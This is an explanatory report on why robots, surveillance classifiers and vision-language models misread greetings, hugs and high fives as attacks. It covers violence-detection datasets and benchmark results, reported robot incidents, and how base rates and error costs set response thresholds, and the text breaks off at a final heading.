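# When machines mistake a greeting for an attack: how autonomous systems misread harmless signals, and what follows

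## What does it mean for a machine to mistake a greeting for an attack?

Security cameras, driverless cars, patrol robots and air-defence systems all encounter people and machines that they do not control. Their software has to classify each encounter as harmless or threatening, and sometimes it labels a wave, a hug or a car backing out of a parking space as a threat. Engineers call this error a false alarm, or a false positive. The machine then acts on the label. The result may be no worse than a siren sounding needlessly, but the person or machine on the receiving end may react, and that reaction can look hostile too.

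In this report, a machine mistakes a greeting for an attack when the sender meant no harm but the machine's own processing classified the signal as a threat. The machine doesn't have to feel fear or take offence. Many videos show robots flailing at people, but they rarely show whether the robot made this mistake, because hardly any reveal what label, if any, its software had produced.

A harmless signal is any movement, message or manoeuvre whose sender intends no harm. Greetings are the most familiar kind, but they are harder to recognise than they seem.

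### A greeting is a convention

A convention is a rule that gives a signal its meaning only because both parties follow it. An open palm, for example, means "hello" only among people who have learned to use it that way.

The social scientist Adam Kendon filmed people greeting one another and defined a greeting as an exchange of gestures or words in which each person signals to the other that he has been seen. In *Designing Social Greetings in Human Robot Interaction*, Heenan, Greenberg and colleagues turned his observations into a program for a small humanoid robot and summarised the usual Western sequence. One person sees the other and decides to greet. A salutation from a distance follows, often a wave with the hand raised and the open palm facing the other person. The two then approach, mostly looking away from each other. Within about three metres they look back and tend to show their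 palms, and at about 1.6 metres or less they exchange a close salutation, such as a handshake, an embrace, a bow or a kiss on the cheek.

A camera records only the movements of a greeting, and these can be the same as the movements of an assault. One person turns to face another, raises an arm, steps closer and reaches into the other's space. For a moment the two may stand less than 45 centimetres apart, a distance that people normally reserve for those they are close to.

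Speed and closeness help distinguish an attack from a greeting, although a delighted friend also moves fast and comes close. Heenan and colleagues describe an experiment in which a hidden operator drove a robot up to people in conversation to get their attention. The experimenters varied the interruption from benign to aggressive by changing the robot's speed, gaze, head movement, rotation and distance, and people read the robot's urgency from those cues. In that experiment people were judging a robot, but a machine's sensors can measure most of the same cues in people.

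Even a plain wave puts some pressure on the person it greets. In *It was a Pleasure Meeting You*, Holthaus and Wachsmuth chose a short glance over a wave as a receptionist robot's opening signal to visitors. They called hand waving "more aggressive" because it pushes the other person to react. They also argue that a robot's social signals work only if they match what the receiver expects, and expectations vary from place to place. Heenan and colleagues report another study in which one robot bowed with a Japanese greeting and another raised its hand with an Arabic one. Egyptian participants preferred the robot that raised its hand, while Japanese participants had no strong preference. Anderson and Shumailov point out in *Situational Awareness and Adversarial Machine Learning* that a pedestrian in Naples or Delhi who raises a hand at an oncoming car wants it to slow down.

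People are fairly good at judging intent. Anderson and Shumailov remark that even a dog can tell a kick from a stumble, and they credit long biological and cultural evolution for this ability. No such evolution has prepared robots to read people, or people to read robots. On a pavement near the Berkeley campus, a food-delivery robot sped up as Shumailov tried to pass and kept bumping into him until he stepped into the road. He felt attacked, though the robot's screen showed a smiling face throughout, and he had no way to tell the robot so. Its software may well have detected only an obstacle.

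### From sensor to action

A machine reacts to a raised arm in four steps. First, it detects that something is there and picks out its parts. Second, it classifies what it has found, usually with a score for how well the label fits. Third, it decides whether the score justifies acting. Fourth, it responds, with anything from a log entry to a shot. Real systems blur these steps, and many involve a person in the third, but the division is useful because each step can go wrong in a different way.

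Suppose a camera over a loading bay films a lorry driver waving to a colleague. At the detection step, the software has to find the driver and recognise that the object rising beside his head is an arm. In bad light, or if his sleeve is bulky, it may detect only a long object moving quickly at head height. Every later step then uses that false description, and even a perfect classifier could not correct it.

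Even if the software finds the arm and traces its path correctly, it can still label a wave as a strike. Much of the difference between the two lies outside the arm's movement, in the driver's face, what he did ten seconds earlier, and whether the two men know each other. In 2014 Heenan and colleagues wrote that robots could not read such nuances or apply the history of an encounter. Recognition software has improved greatly since then, but the few seconds of video it receives still often lack the information it needs.

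The third error can occur even when the classifier has worked properly, so improving the camera will not fix it. Suppose the classifier reports "strike, 55 per cent", which is barely better than a coin toss. The system acts against the sender when the probability of a threat exceeds a set level, called the response threshold. If the designers set that threshold at 50 per cent, or if the software discards the score and passes on only the word "strike", the system treats a doubtful label as certain.

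The last step is the response, which can be out of proportion to what the earlier steps produced. Anderson and Shumailov imagine a robotaxi facing a pedestrian who has walked into the road with a hand up. The car can stop or creep forward with its horn blaring. Either choice might rest on a misreading of the hand, but neither does much damage. If the car drove on at full speed instead, the same misreading would become a grave error.

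The response step can also go wrong by itself. Futurism's *Video Shows Man Bleeding After Flailing Robot Kicks Him in Nose* describes a Unitree G1, a 35-kilogram humanoid from a Chinese manufacturer, that lost its balance during a show, thrashed on the ground and bloodied the nose of a man who had tried to catch it. Eren Chen, who says he works for a competing robot maker, blamed training that rewards the robot for getting back up by any means. Chen is an outsider, but if he is right, the robot's software never judged the man to be a threat, and what looked like violence was the robot trying to get up after a fall.

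All these failures can look identical from the outside. A bystander sees a raised arm and then a lunge, and only the machine's internal records could show which step produced the lunge.

### Four outcomes and three rates

Whatever happens inside the machine, each encounter ends in one of four ways:

| | The system flags a threat | The system flags nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **The sender intends harm** | Correct alarm | Miss (false negative) |
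| **The sender intends no harm** | False alarm (false positive) | Correct pass |

A miss is a real threat that the system classifies as harmless. A system could avoid every miss by flagging everyone, but it would be useless, so engineers describe a detector with two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of real threats that it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that it leaves unflagged. If ten intruders come to a fence in a year and the system flags nine, its sensitivity is 90 per cent. If a thousand harmless visitors come to the same fence and the system leaves 950 unflagged, its specificity is 95 per cent.

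The base rate is the proportion of real threats among the encounters a system judges. At this fence it is ten in 1,010, or about one per cent. Unlike sensitivity and specificity, which describe the detector, the base rate depends on where the detector is installed, so the same detector will produce a very different mix of true and false alarms at a quiet warehouse and on a contested border.

The rows of the table depend on what the sender meant, which no sensor records. Whoever prepares examples for training or testing a detector therefore has to infer the intention, usually from what happened next.

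### Two patrol robots at a boundary

In an invented example of the machine-to-machine version, the owners of two neighbouring sites each run a patrol robot, and the robots come from different makers. One night both robots reach the shared boundary at the same moment. Robot A raises its arm, a movement its maker programmed as a greeting. Robot B's camera records the movement.

The two robots are peers. A system's peer is another machine, or a person, that it meets as an equal and does not control. Robot A's greeting counts as harmless because of what the robot's maker and owner want from it. Anderson and Shumailov observe that a robot's intent is in some sense its programmer's.

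Patrol robots have been in use for years. Fast Company's *A Robot Security Guard Allegedly Attacked Toddler In A Mall* (2016) reported on one that knocked over a 17-month-old child in a Californian shopping centre. However, searches of the web and news coverage, including a second round in 2026, found no documented case of a robot attacking another machine over a greeting gesture. The searches did not include an entry-by-entry check of the public incident databases, so those may contain a case that was missed.

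### The nearest real cases

The closest case on record involves a customer and a humanoid robot at an electronics shop in Saratov, Russia. The shop posted footage of them on 31 August 2026. According to Mint's *Russian store robot video viral*, the man shook hands with an employee, then held out his hand to the robot, which did not take it. He pushed the robot lightly, and it moved towards him, swinging its arms and kicking, until a worker grabbed it from behind. Nobody reported an injury.

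The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Attacks Customer in Russian Electronics Store* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the intergovernmental organisation's incident monitor, describes this as an attack in response to the push. The footage is not enough to support that description. Mint lists a self-balancing reflex, a faulty orientation sensor, remote control and a staged advertisement as possible explanations. Staging deserves some consideration because the shop regularly puts the robot in comic promotional videos, as Aktuálně.cz's *Choval se jako opilý. Robot napadl zákazníka, rval se i s personálem* notes, and called the trigger a mystery in its own statement. A Romanian account, *Un robot umanoid era să ia la bătaie clienții unui magazin*, adds that nothing in the recording shows the machine registering the push as an attack. Even if it had, the trigger would have been a shove, since the robot did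 not move when it was greeted.

An incident at a Chinese festival in February 2025 may have involved an actual greeting. OECD's *Malfunctioning Humanoid Robot Attacks Festival Attendee* (2025), another AI-generated summary, describes a Unitree H1 attacking a visitor who had extended a hand for a handshake, and attributes the behaviour to a programming or sensor error. Daily Mail's *Chilling moment humanoid robot 'attacks' crowd at Chinese festival* (2025) reports that the organisers called it a "simple robot failure". ScienceAlert's *viral footage of robot headbutting woman raises safety questions* describes a dispute over whether the robot lunged or tripped, and adds that people often steer such machines by remote control. The first two sources place the incident in Tianjin, but ScienceAlert places it in Taishan. This evidence is too weak to support a general claim about robots misreading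 handshakes.

Other human-robot incidents seem to have been ordinary malfunctions. After a humanoid grabbed a student in Xi'an, the robotics researcher Gao Huan suggested that the cause was faulty motion control or too few safeguards on site, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Grabs Student in China, Fueling Public Demo Safety Concerns*. Infobae's *Cinco casos en los que un robot atacó a un humano* (2026) describes five supposed attacks and attributes most documented incidents to software or calibration faults. In one of the five, a dancing G1 turned unexpectedly and struck a child in the front row with an outstretched arm.

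Two news reports describe machines hitting other machines, but nothing in either suggests that one machine had classified the other as hostile. News.ru's *Робот-боец случайно вырубил напарника на глазах у зрителей* describes a choreographed martial-arts display in China where one G1 caught its neighbour with a spinning kick and knocked it down. Futurism's *robotaxi smashes delivery robot* describes a driverless Waymo taxi that braked hard but still struck a Serve delivery robot at four miles per hour, after the robot had stopped unexpectedly short of the kerb. The taxi collision resembles the boundary example in that two companies' machines met in public and one did something the other's software had not predicted.

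The evidence therefore has to come from neighbouring fields, each of which covers only part of the chain. Surveillance systems show how software labels ordinary objects and movements and how people act on those labels. At Kenwood High School in Maryland, for example, a gun detector flagged a pupil's bag of crisps. Driverless cars meet each other daily with no human in between, and some robotaxis have honked at one another in a car park. For software agents, which carry out tasks and exchange messages on someone's behalf, the harmless signal is text. Air defence has the deadliest record, because the response is a missile and the misidentified aircraft may be friendly or civilian. Much of the evidence on long exchanges, in which each side keeps reacting to the other, comes from simulated crises. Researchers can run the same confrontation many times but cannot be sure that deployed machines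 would behave the same way.

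## Why do friendly movements look like attacks to a recognition system?

Software that searches camera footage for violence provides the most direct evidence of how machines misread friendly movements. Researchers have been building these detectors for well over a decade, mainly to spare security staff from watching hours of video for an event that lasts a few seconds. Hugs, claps and high fives are known to trigger false alarms.

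### What a classifier gets from half a second of video

A digital video is a series of still frames, often thirty a second. Many classifiers split it into short runs of frames and label each run separately. Sernani, Falcionelli and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning for automatic violence detection*, tested models that worked on runs of 16 frames, or just over half a second. For their three main models, the software first shrank each frame from 1,920 by 1,080 pixels to 112 by 112. A face 100 pixels across in the original becomes about six pixels wide and ten high, too coarse to show a smile.

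Two of the models then passed the run of frames through C3D, a neural network that other researchers had trained to tell sports apart. C3D slides small filters over the stacked frames. Each filter covers a few neighbouring pixels in three successive frames, so it can respond to a change over time, such as an edge moving quickly to the left. Later layers combine these responses into larger patterns, and the network outputs 4,096 numbers that describe the half-second. A final classifier, trained on labelled examples, draws a boundary through the space of possible descriptions and labels everything on one side "violent" and everything on the other "non-violent".

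The boundary can only be based on visible differences between the two sets of examples. Punches, slaps and stabbings involve fast limbs, bodies closing in on each other, and contact, and many of them begin with a raised arm. If the harmless examples mostly show people walking or standing, these features separate the two sets very well, so training will base the boundary on them. The system then classes a high five as an attack because it combines a raised arm, a quick swing and a sharp contact. A hug is slower, but the contact lasts longer and the two bodies overlap, which makes it hard to tell whose arm is doing what. Held objects can also mislead the system. At Kenwood High School, the position of the pupil's hands around his bag of crisps seems to have contributed to the gun alert.

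This explanation rests mostly on which clips the models get wrong. Sernani and colleagues attribute the errors to fast movement and physical contact, which fits the results, but the 4,096 numbers have no named meanings, so nobody can tell from them why a clip received a particular label.

### The AIRTLab tests

To measure the problem, a group at the Università Politecnica delle Marche in Italy filmed harmless actions that resemble attacks. *A dataset for automatic violence detection in videos* (Bianculli, Falcionelli and colleagues, 2020) describes the resulting AIRTLab dataset, which has 230 clips of violence and 120 of harmless behaviour, 350 in total.

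Groups of two to four amateur actors performed all the scenes in one room. For the violent clips, they pretended to punch, kick, slap, club, stab and shoot one another. For the harmless ones, they hugged, clapped, gave high fives, celebrated and gesticulated. Two cameras in different corners recorded each performance, so the 120 harmless clips show only 60 performances. The average clip lasts 5.6 seconds.

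Sernani and colleagues cut the clips into 3,537 segments of 16 frames. They trained each model on 80 per cent of the segments, tested it on the rest, and repeated this five times with different random divisions. Two of their three main models used C3D, one with a support vector machine as its final classifier (a method that looks for the widest gap between two sets of examples) and one with a small neural network. The other model, a ConvLSTM, carries information forward from frame to frame and learned from the AIRTLab segments alone. They also trained and tested all three on Hockey Fight, an older collection of 1,000 ice-hockey clips. The averages were:

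| Model | AIRTLab sensitivity | AIRTLab specificity | Hockey Fight sensitivity | Hockey Fight specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3D with support vector machine | 97.06% | 94.14% | 97.82% | 97.90% |
| C3D with small neural network | 97.82% | 91.12% | 96.93% | 96.40% |
| ConvLSTM | 98.28% | 94.83% | 96.44% | 96.70% |

On the AIRTLab clips, all three models were more accurate on violence than on hugs and high fives. The C3D model with the support vector machine missed about 3 per cent of the violent segments and raised a false alarm on nearly 6 per cent of the harmless ones. With the small neural network, false alarms rose to almost 9 per cent. In the test where that model's two error rates differed most, it flagged 28 of 232 harmless segments as violent and missed 6 of 476 violent ones.

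The gap nearly disappears on the hockey clips, as one would expect if the look-alikes had caused it. But the datasets also differ in another way. Hockey Fight has equal numbers of violent and harmless clips, whereas AIRTLab has almost two violent clips for every harmless one, so a model trained on it is right more often if it guesses "violent" when the evidence is weak. Sernani and colleagues accept that this imbalance may explain part of the gap, but their tests don't show how much.

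Ten other models used networks originally trained to recognise objects in photographs. All ten mislabelled a larger share of the harmless segments than of the violent ones. Three had failed to learn the task and labelled every segment violent in all five tests. They still scored 67 per cent for accuracy, because 67 per cent of the test segments were violent. A buyer who saw only that figure might take such a model for a mediocre detector, when it cannot distinguish violent segments from harmless ones at all.

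Sernani and colleagues warn against generalising from their results, since amateur actors in one room do not produce real violence. The random split also seems to have been applied to segments rather than whole performances. One half-second of a hug could therefore be in the training set and the next in the test set, or the same moment could appear in both from different cameras. If so, much of the test set showed performances the models had been trained on, and they would probably do worse on a hug that was not in the training data.

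The rates also apply to half-second segments, and an average clip yields about ten of them. If a system raised the alarm whenever it classified any one segment as violent, and errors were independent, a false-alarm rate of 6 per cent per segment would mean a 45 per cent chance of an alarm per hug. Errors in neighbouring segments probably cluster, which would lower that figure, but Sernani and colleagues expect that scanning long footage this way might produce too many false alarms. They suggest flagging a stretch of video only after several segments in a row are classified as violent. In places where fights are rare, even a low error rate can produce more false alarms than true ones.

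### Too few look-alikes, and scenes unlike the training scenes

The shortage of harmless scenes that could be confused with violence continued after the AIRTLab project. In *DVD*, Kollias, Senadeera and colleagues (2025) reviewed the datasets commonly used to train violence detectors and found that they under-represent such scenes, including high fives. Their own dataset of 500 YouTube videos, with about 2.7 million frames, deliberately includes handshakes, hugs and high fives. They also gave labellers specific guidance on handshakes and playful gestures.

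Adding look-alikes to the training data doesn't fully solve the problem, though. The main AIRTLab models trained on hundreds of segments of hugs, claps and high fives, and they still misread between 5 and 9 per cent of such segments in the test.

Another part of the problem is that a classifier learns whatever separates its examples, including the scenery. Kollias and colleagues note that in the Hockey Fight dataset almost everyone wears the same kind of sports clothing and the fight fills nearly the whole frame. In film scenes, the crew placed the cameras for the best shot. RWF-2000, a widely used set of surveillance clips, has few night scenes, while VioPeru, a Peruvian set, consists mostly of them. A detector trained on close-ups from an ice rink may be useless for judging two people embracing at the far end of a dark car park. The AIRTLab experiments don't show how serious this problem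 is, because Sernani and colleagues trained their models afresh for each dataset before testing them on it.

In *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?*, Mokhtari, Mancas and Vandenbulcke (2026) reused a detector for people and weapons that they had trained earlier on a different kind of material. In one clip without violence, the detector reported a pistol and a rocket-propelled grenade, and the system called for a security operator based on those two reports alone. The change of material is a plausible cause, but they did not isolate its effect.

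A robot would be even less familiar to the recognition system. These datasets consist of footage of people, so a patrol robot trained on them has no examples of another robot raising its arm in greeting or in attack.

### What the clip leaves out

Most training clips are too short to show what led up to a movement, such as two friends spotting each other across the room a minute before a high five. According to Kollias and colleagues, every clip in RWF-2000 and VioPeru lasts five seconds, and those in Hockey Fight and a similar collection of film scenes last less than three.

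Training labels can add to this confusion. In the AIRTLab tests, every segment from a violent clip was labelled "violent", including any half-second in which the actors were still walking towards each other. A model trained on such segments may learn to treat the approach as part of an attack, although people approach each other in much the same way before a hug.

Kollias and colleagues criticise whole-video labels for ignoring such changes over time. In DVD, four annotators marked violence frame by frame, and a label was kept only if at least three agreed. The annotators were also told to include a little extra footage before and after each violent event, as well as brief pauses in which nobody struck anyone but people kept up a confrontational posture. These rules make sense for finding fights, but they also mean that some frames labelled "violent" show people merely standing close together.

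Some newer systems ignore movement altogether. Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues (2026), in *VESSI*, describe a tool for police investigators that takes one frame per second and judges each frame separately. They chose this design because it is quick and works with many models, and they acknowledge that it ignores the continuity between frames. In a single frame taken before the hand lands, a high five may be indistinguishable from a slap.

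Recognition systems often lack sound as well. Mokhtari and colleagues asked two people to watch film and web clips and decide whether a security operator would need to look at them. One person relied on sound or speech in 86 per cent of the clips he or she flagged, and the other in 94 per cent. A camera without a microphone misses these cues. However, when the researchers gave their software a list of the sounds in each clip, its accuracy improved only slightly, partly because the sound recogniser detected gunshots far better than the noises of a fistfight.

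A system can also lose context that it has recorded. In one version of the software, a language model searched a store of observations about each clip, and a search for weapons returned the weapon detections without the scene descriptions around them. This version wrongly flagged 13 clips that a simpler version had passed, and false detections misled it in 8 of those cases. The simpler version used the same language model but gave it every observation in chronological order, so each supposed weapon appeared beside a description that made it implausible.

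### Two labels and nothing in between

A detector with only two labels must assign one of them to every movement, even a movement unlike anything in its training data. The AIRTLab models had no third label for doubtful cases.

People use an "unsure" option when they have one. In Mokhtari and colleagues' study, two annotators independently judged the same 30 clips and could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure". Both chose "unsure" for the same two clips, one of people exchanging threatening stares and one of a dead whale bursting as someone cut it open. A detector with only the labels "violent" and "non-violent" would have had to assign one of them to the stares.

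How broadly designers define a label can matter as much as how many labels there are. Mokhtari and colleagues also had a language model read transcripts of the speech in the clips and mark threats. Their first definition of a threat included giving orders, and the model marked 715 lines, many of them ordinary commands in film dialogue. When they limited the definition to threats of violence, the model marked only 129 lines in the same transcripts. These counts don't show how many of the 129 lines were real threats, but they do show that the wording of a designer's definition can cause false alarms.

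### Asking a model whether it sees a fight

The wording of a definition matters more now because many recent systems use vision-language models, which take images or video together with text and produce text in response. An operator can enter a question in plain English without first collecting examples of fights, which researchers call zero-shot use.

Thuau, Haidar and Chelouah (2025), in *Federated Learning for Video Violence Detection*, tested vision-language models on 2,000 clips, half of them violent, by asking whether each video showed a fight scene, yes or no. The best model, a version of Ovis2 with eight billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), was right on 95.8 per cent of the clips. A version half that size was right on 60.75 per cent, where random guessing would score about 50. On a mixed set of 800 clips, another vision-language model, LLaVA-NeXT-Video, did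 about as well without any special training as a much smaller network trained specifically on fight videos, with both scoring just under 91 per cent.

Results on films and web videos can be even better. The strongest system in Mokhtari and colleagues' comparison, a single model given both picture and sound, reached an F1 score of 0.968 on 799 clips. F1 falls with both misses and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. But most of the clips their annotators examined were clear-cut, so a high score on such clips is little evidence of how well a system handles hugs.

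The results of Cavasin and colleagues are much less reassuring. They tested four models of about seven billion parameters each, released between 2023 and early 2025, on surveillance videos of crimes. For 5,909 frames from 65 of the videos, they checked by eye whether the crime was recognisable in the frame. They also ran the models on 50 ordinary videos in which none of the crimes occurred:

| Model | Frames without a visible crime that it flagged | Frames with a visible crime that it flagged | Average share of frames flagged in ordinary videos |
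|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 6.44% | 25.35% | 0.07% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 17.81% | 40.73% | 1.43% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 54.97% | 78.32% | 17.11% |
| InstructBLIP | 81.95% | 94.71% | 41.91% |

The models received the same frames and questions, but their false-alarm rates in the crime videos ranged from about one frame in sixteen to more than four in five. InstructBLIP found nearly every visible crime, largely because its answer was nearly always yes. Qwen2.5-VL rarely raised a false alarm but missed the crime in three-quarters of the frames where a person could recognise it.

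All four models raised far more false alarms on crime videos than on ordinary ones. Frames from just before or after a robbery show the same shop and people as the robbery itself, which may be enough to make a model report a crime. But the comparison is uneven, because Cavasin and colleagues asked only about the known crime in each crime video and about all 13 types of crime in the ordinary videos. Many of the questions about ordinary videos, such as one about arson in an empty corridor, were easy to answer with no.

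Each rate in the table combines three wordings of the question. The easy one asked directly whether the frame showed, say, fighting. The medium one asked whether it showed something that "could be interpreted as" fighting, and the hard one whether a human observer could reasonably conclude that it depicted fighting-like behaviour or its consequences. Under the medium wording, LLaVA-1.5 answered "uncertain" for 80 per cent of the frames, although the prompt called for a yes or a no. The software counted "uncertain" as no alarm, so the model flagged only 13.65 per cent of the frames without a visible crime and only 16.99 per cent of those with one. Given the combined rates, the other two wordings must have averaged about 20 per cent and 53 per cent respectively. The medium wording therefore led to somewhat fewer false alarms but many more misses.

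The wording of a prompt can also make a model more likely to deny that something is present. In an early prompt, Mokhtari and colleagues asked a vision-language model to leave out weapons, fire, vehicles and injuries unless they were visible. The model nevertheless ended 91 per cent of its descriptions by saying there were none, sometimes directly after describing a gun. With a more neutral prompt, only 6 per cent contained any denial.

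Not all models lean towards "violent" when the evidence is weak. In a second test, Thuau and colleagues had three vision-language models sort surveillance videos into 13 types of crime or "Normal Video", and the models tended to choose "Normal Video" when they were uncertain. This may be partly because the list splits violence into several labels, such as assault, fighting and robbery, but puts everything harmless under one. Qwen2.5-VL was one of the models tested, and its few false alarms and many misses in the table above fit this tendency. Whether an ambiguous hug is labelled violent therefore depends on the model and the question, and a buyer cannot assume that either kind of error will be more common.

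### Telling the attacker from everyone else

A system designed to intervene in violence must identify who is attacking whom as well as detect the violence, because a person with a raised arm may be shielding his face. *A3Bench* (Baker, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability with about 15,000 multiple-choice questions on 2,683 short clips, 449 of which contain no aggression. The questions have three levels. Basic questions concern one fact, such as what the aggressive act was or who committed it. Compound questions require two facts together, such as the act and its victim. Detailed questions ask who did what to whom.

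The wrong answers are hard to dismiss. Some swap the attacker and the victim, and others put a bystander in the attacker's place. Some questions also include the option that no aggression is taking place. Each question has four to eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 to 25 per cent of the time.

Baker and colleagues tested 17 models and model variants. The best answered 47 per cent of the questions correctly, while 34 people, answering 170 questions between them, got 83.5 per cent right. The models averaged 44 per cent on basic questions and 27 per cent on detailed ones. GPT-5.1, the only commercial model in the test, scored 41 per cent overall. Newer commercial models may well do better.

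The models' errors were lopsided. When asked the role of a person described in the question, they called 37 per cent of the victims and 32 per cent of the bystanders aggressors. Baker and colleagues suspect that the models take closeness, involvement or prominence in the picture as a sign of aggression. If so, they could label either person in a hug an aggressor.

In a separate check, Baker and colleagues asked four of the stronger models to describe in their own words whether the behaviour in a clip was socially appropriate. Most of the four recognised aggressive or inappropriate behaviour in 78 to 90 per cent of the aggressive clips. On the harmless clips, most were right about 60 per cent of the time or less, because they often found aggression or impropriety where there was none. Thuau and colleagues observed the opposite, even though both studies included models from the Ovis and Qwen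 families. The wording of the question may explain some of the difference, since asking whether behaviour is appropriate encourages criticism more than offering a list that includes "Normal Video", and behaviour can be inappropriate without being an attack.

Prompting helped a little. When Baker and colleagues told six models to work out the direction of the interaction and each person's role before answering, the average score rose from 42.5 to 45.3 per cent. Five models improved, and GPT-5.1 got slightly worse.

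### Gestures that change meaning from place to place

Longer clips and sharper pictures would not help a system interpret a gesture whose meaning it has never learned. *Mind the Gesture* (2025), a study from Carnegie Mellon University, examines how AI models handle gestures that are harmless in one country and offensive in another. Its dataset covers 25 gestures in 85 countries. For 288 gesture-country pairs, annotators recorded how offensive the gesture is and in what circumstances.

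Large language models, which work with text, tended to label gestures offensive too often. When the task involved a universal idea such as wishing someone luck, vision-language models defaulted to American customs and frequently suggested a gesture that was inappropriate in the country concerned. Image generators detected offensive gestures better in American settings than elsewhere.

These results suggest that a robot relying on such a model might misread a harmless gesture as offensive and then reply with one that is rude. They don't show that a security camera would mistake a foreign greeting for an attack, because they concern insults rather than violence.

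Training data for violence detectors may not correct this. Kollias and colleagues searched for videos in six languages, including Chinese and Hindi, to represent more cultures. They then removed cases where cultural differences made it unclear whether a scene counted as violent. This keeps the labels consistent but removes gestures whose meaning depends on where people make them, so a detector that learns from the remaining videos isn't trained on them.

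## When does a doubtful signal trigger a response?

Every detector makes mistakes, so a system needs a threshold for responding. Ideally, the system responds only when a threat is probable enough that acting does less damage, on average, than holding back. To apply this threshold, it must estimate how probable a threat is after the detector raises an alarm.

### What an alarm is worth

In the invented example of the two patrol robots, Robot A raises its arm in greeting and Robot B's detector flags an attack. Suppose the detector has a sensitivity of 97.06 per cent and a specificity of 94.14 per cent, the same as one of the models that Sernani and colleagues tested on acted hugs and fights. These rates are only illustrative, since they describe half-second clips of people, not robots. Suppose also that one encounter in 10,000 at this boundary is hostile.

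In a million encounters, 100 would then be hostile, and the detector would flag 97 of them. It would also flag 5.86 per cent of the 999,900 harmless encounters, or 58,594. Of Robot B's 58,691 alarms, only about one in 605 (0.165 per cent) would mean a real threat.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer in one line:

P(threat, given an alarm) = (base rate × sensitivity) / (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity))

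The fraction is the number of true alarms divided by the number of all alarms. Harmless encounters are so common here that even a small error rate among them produces far more false alarms than true ones.

Most people overestimate the chance that an alarm is real because they consider how good the detector is and forget how rare the threat is. This mistake is called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, illustrates it with a medical test that is right 99 per cent of the time, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1 per cent chance of being ill.

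Axelsson was writing about software that looks for break-ins in computer logs. He imagined a small site that records a million log entries a day and suffers two break-ins, each leaving traces in about ten entries. Even if the software caught every trace and wrongly flagged only one harmless entry in 100,000, only two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2 per cent would be real. Axelsson's frequencies were informed guesses, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact figures. When threats are rare, the false-alarm rate matters far more than sensitivity. If Robot B's detector caught every attack, one alarm in 587 would be real instead of one in 605. If it raised half as many false alarms, about one in 300 would be real.

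An operator who keeps records can directly measure the share of alarms that turned out to be real. At a school with a gun detector, the share of alerts that needed police is a rough equivalent.

Many detectors output a score instead of a bare alarm. The score depends on the base rate of threats in the training examples, so "90 per cent" is not the probability of a threat in a place where the base rate is different. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a formula for correcting the score when the base rate changes, provided that threats and harmless cases each look the same in the new place as in the old. A score of 90 per cent that was accurate for the AIRTLab segments, two-thirds of which were violent, would fall to about 0.04 per cent at Robot B's boundary.

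### How likely is likely enough?

A probability of 0.165 per cent sounds too low to act on, but that depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability of a threat, and count correct decisions as costing nothing. If Robot B acts, it does needless harm with probability 1 − p, so acting costs (1 − p) × C(false alarm) on average. If it holds back, it lets an attack through with probability p, so holding back costs p × C(miss). Acting is cheaper when

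(1 − p) × C(false alarm) < p × C(miss)

Solving for p gives the response threshold:

p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

Ling and Sheng (2008) set out this derivation in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, building on Elkan's work. They also show that the cost of correct decisions can be set to zero without loss of generality, because only the extra cost of the wrong decision over the right one affects the choice.

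If a false alarm and a miss are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent, which is the default in most classifiers. When a miss is worse, the threshold falls, and it can be right to act on something that is probably harmless. Elkan's example is a bank that refuses a large credit card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

If an undetected attack would cost Robot B's owner £50,000 and a needless guard call-out costs £50, a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm. The threshold is therefore 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. The chance that the alarm is real is 0.165 per cent, which is above the threshold, so Robot B should call the guard. Over 605 alarms, the needless call-outs would cost about £30,000, while ignoring the one real attack would cost £50,000.

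If Robot B can respond only by ramming Robot A, a false alarm might cause £2,500 of damage. A miss then costs only 20 times as much as a false alarm, so the threshold rises to 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent. The same alarm now falls far short of the threshold, and Robot B should hold back, even though the detector and the encounter are unchanged. A machine that can respond in several ways therefore needs a separate threshold for each response.

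Location matters as much as the harm from each kind of error, because it affects how often encounters are hostile. Ling and Sheng point out that doubling this base rate has the same effect on the decision as doubling the harm from a miss. At a boundary where more than about one encounter in 330 was hostile, a single alarm would justify ramming even at a ratio of 20 to 1.

Whether a doubtful signal triggers a response also depends on whose losses the designer counts. If Robot A's owner had to pay for the damage and Robot B's owner lost only £50 in scratched paint, a designer who counted only the £50 would correctly calculate the 0.1 per cent threshold and program Robot B to ram. Robot B would then hit about 604 harmless robots for every attacker.

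### Moving the threshold and sharpening the sensor

So far this report has treated the detector's error rates as fixed, but a designer can change them. In signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, each encounter gets a single score for how much it looks like an attack. Attacks tend to score higher than harmless encounters, but the two ranges overlap. The detector flags everything above a cutoff.

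Lowering the cutoff catches more attacks but also flags more greetings, and raising it does the opposite. Axelsson's comic example of a very low cutoff is a rule that labels anything with a large red nose a clown. The rule finds all the clowns but also mislabels Rudolph the reindeer.

If Robot B's scores formed two bell curves of equal width, its error rates would imply that the averages lie about 3.5 standard deviations apart (a standard deviation measures how widely the scores on each curve spread). Raising the cutoff until only one harmless encounter in 1,000 set off an alarm would then lower sensitivity from 97 to about 64 per cent, so more than a third of attackers would go unnoticed. Roughly one alarm in 17, or 6 per cent, would be real, which is enough to justify even ramming at 20 to 1.

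Moving the cutoff reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. Reducing both takes better information, for example from a sharper camera, a longer clip or a microphone, which moves the two curves further apart. If the averages were 4.5 standard deviations apart, the designer could choose a cutoff that flags 98.5 per cent of attacks and only 1 per cent of harmless encounters. Both rates would improve, but because attacks are so rare, about 99 per cent of alarms would still be false.

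### The smoke detector principle

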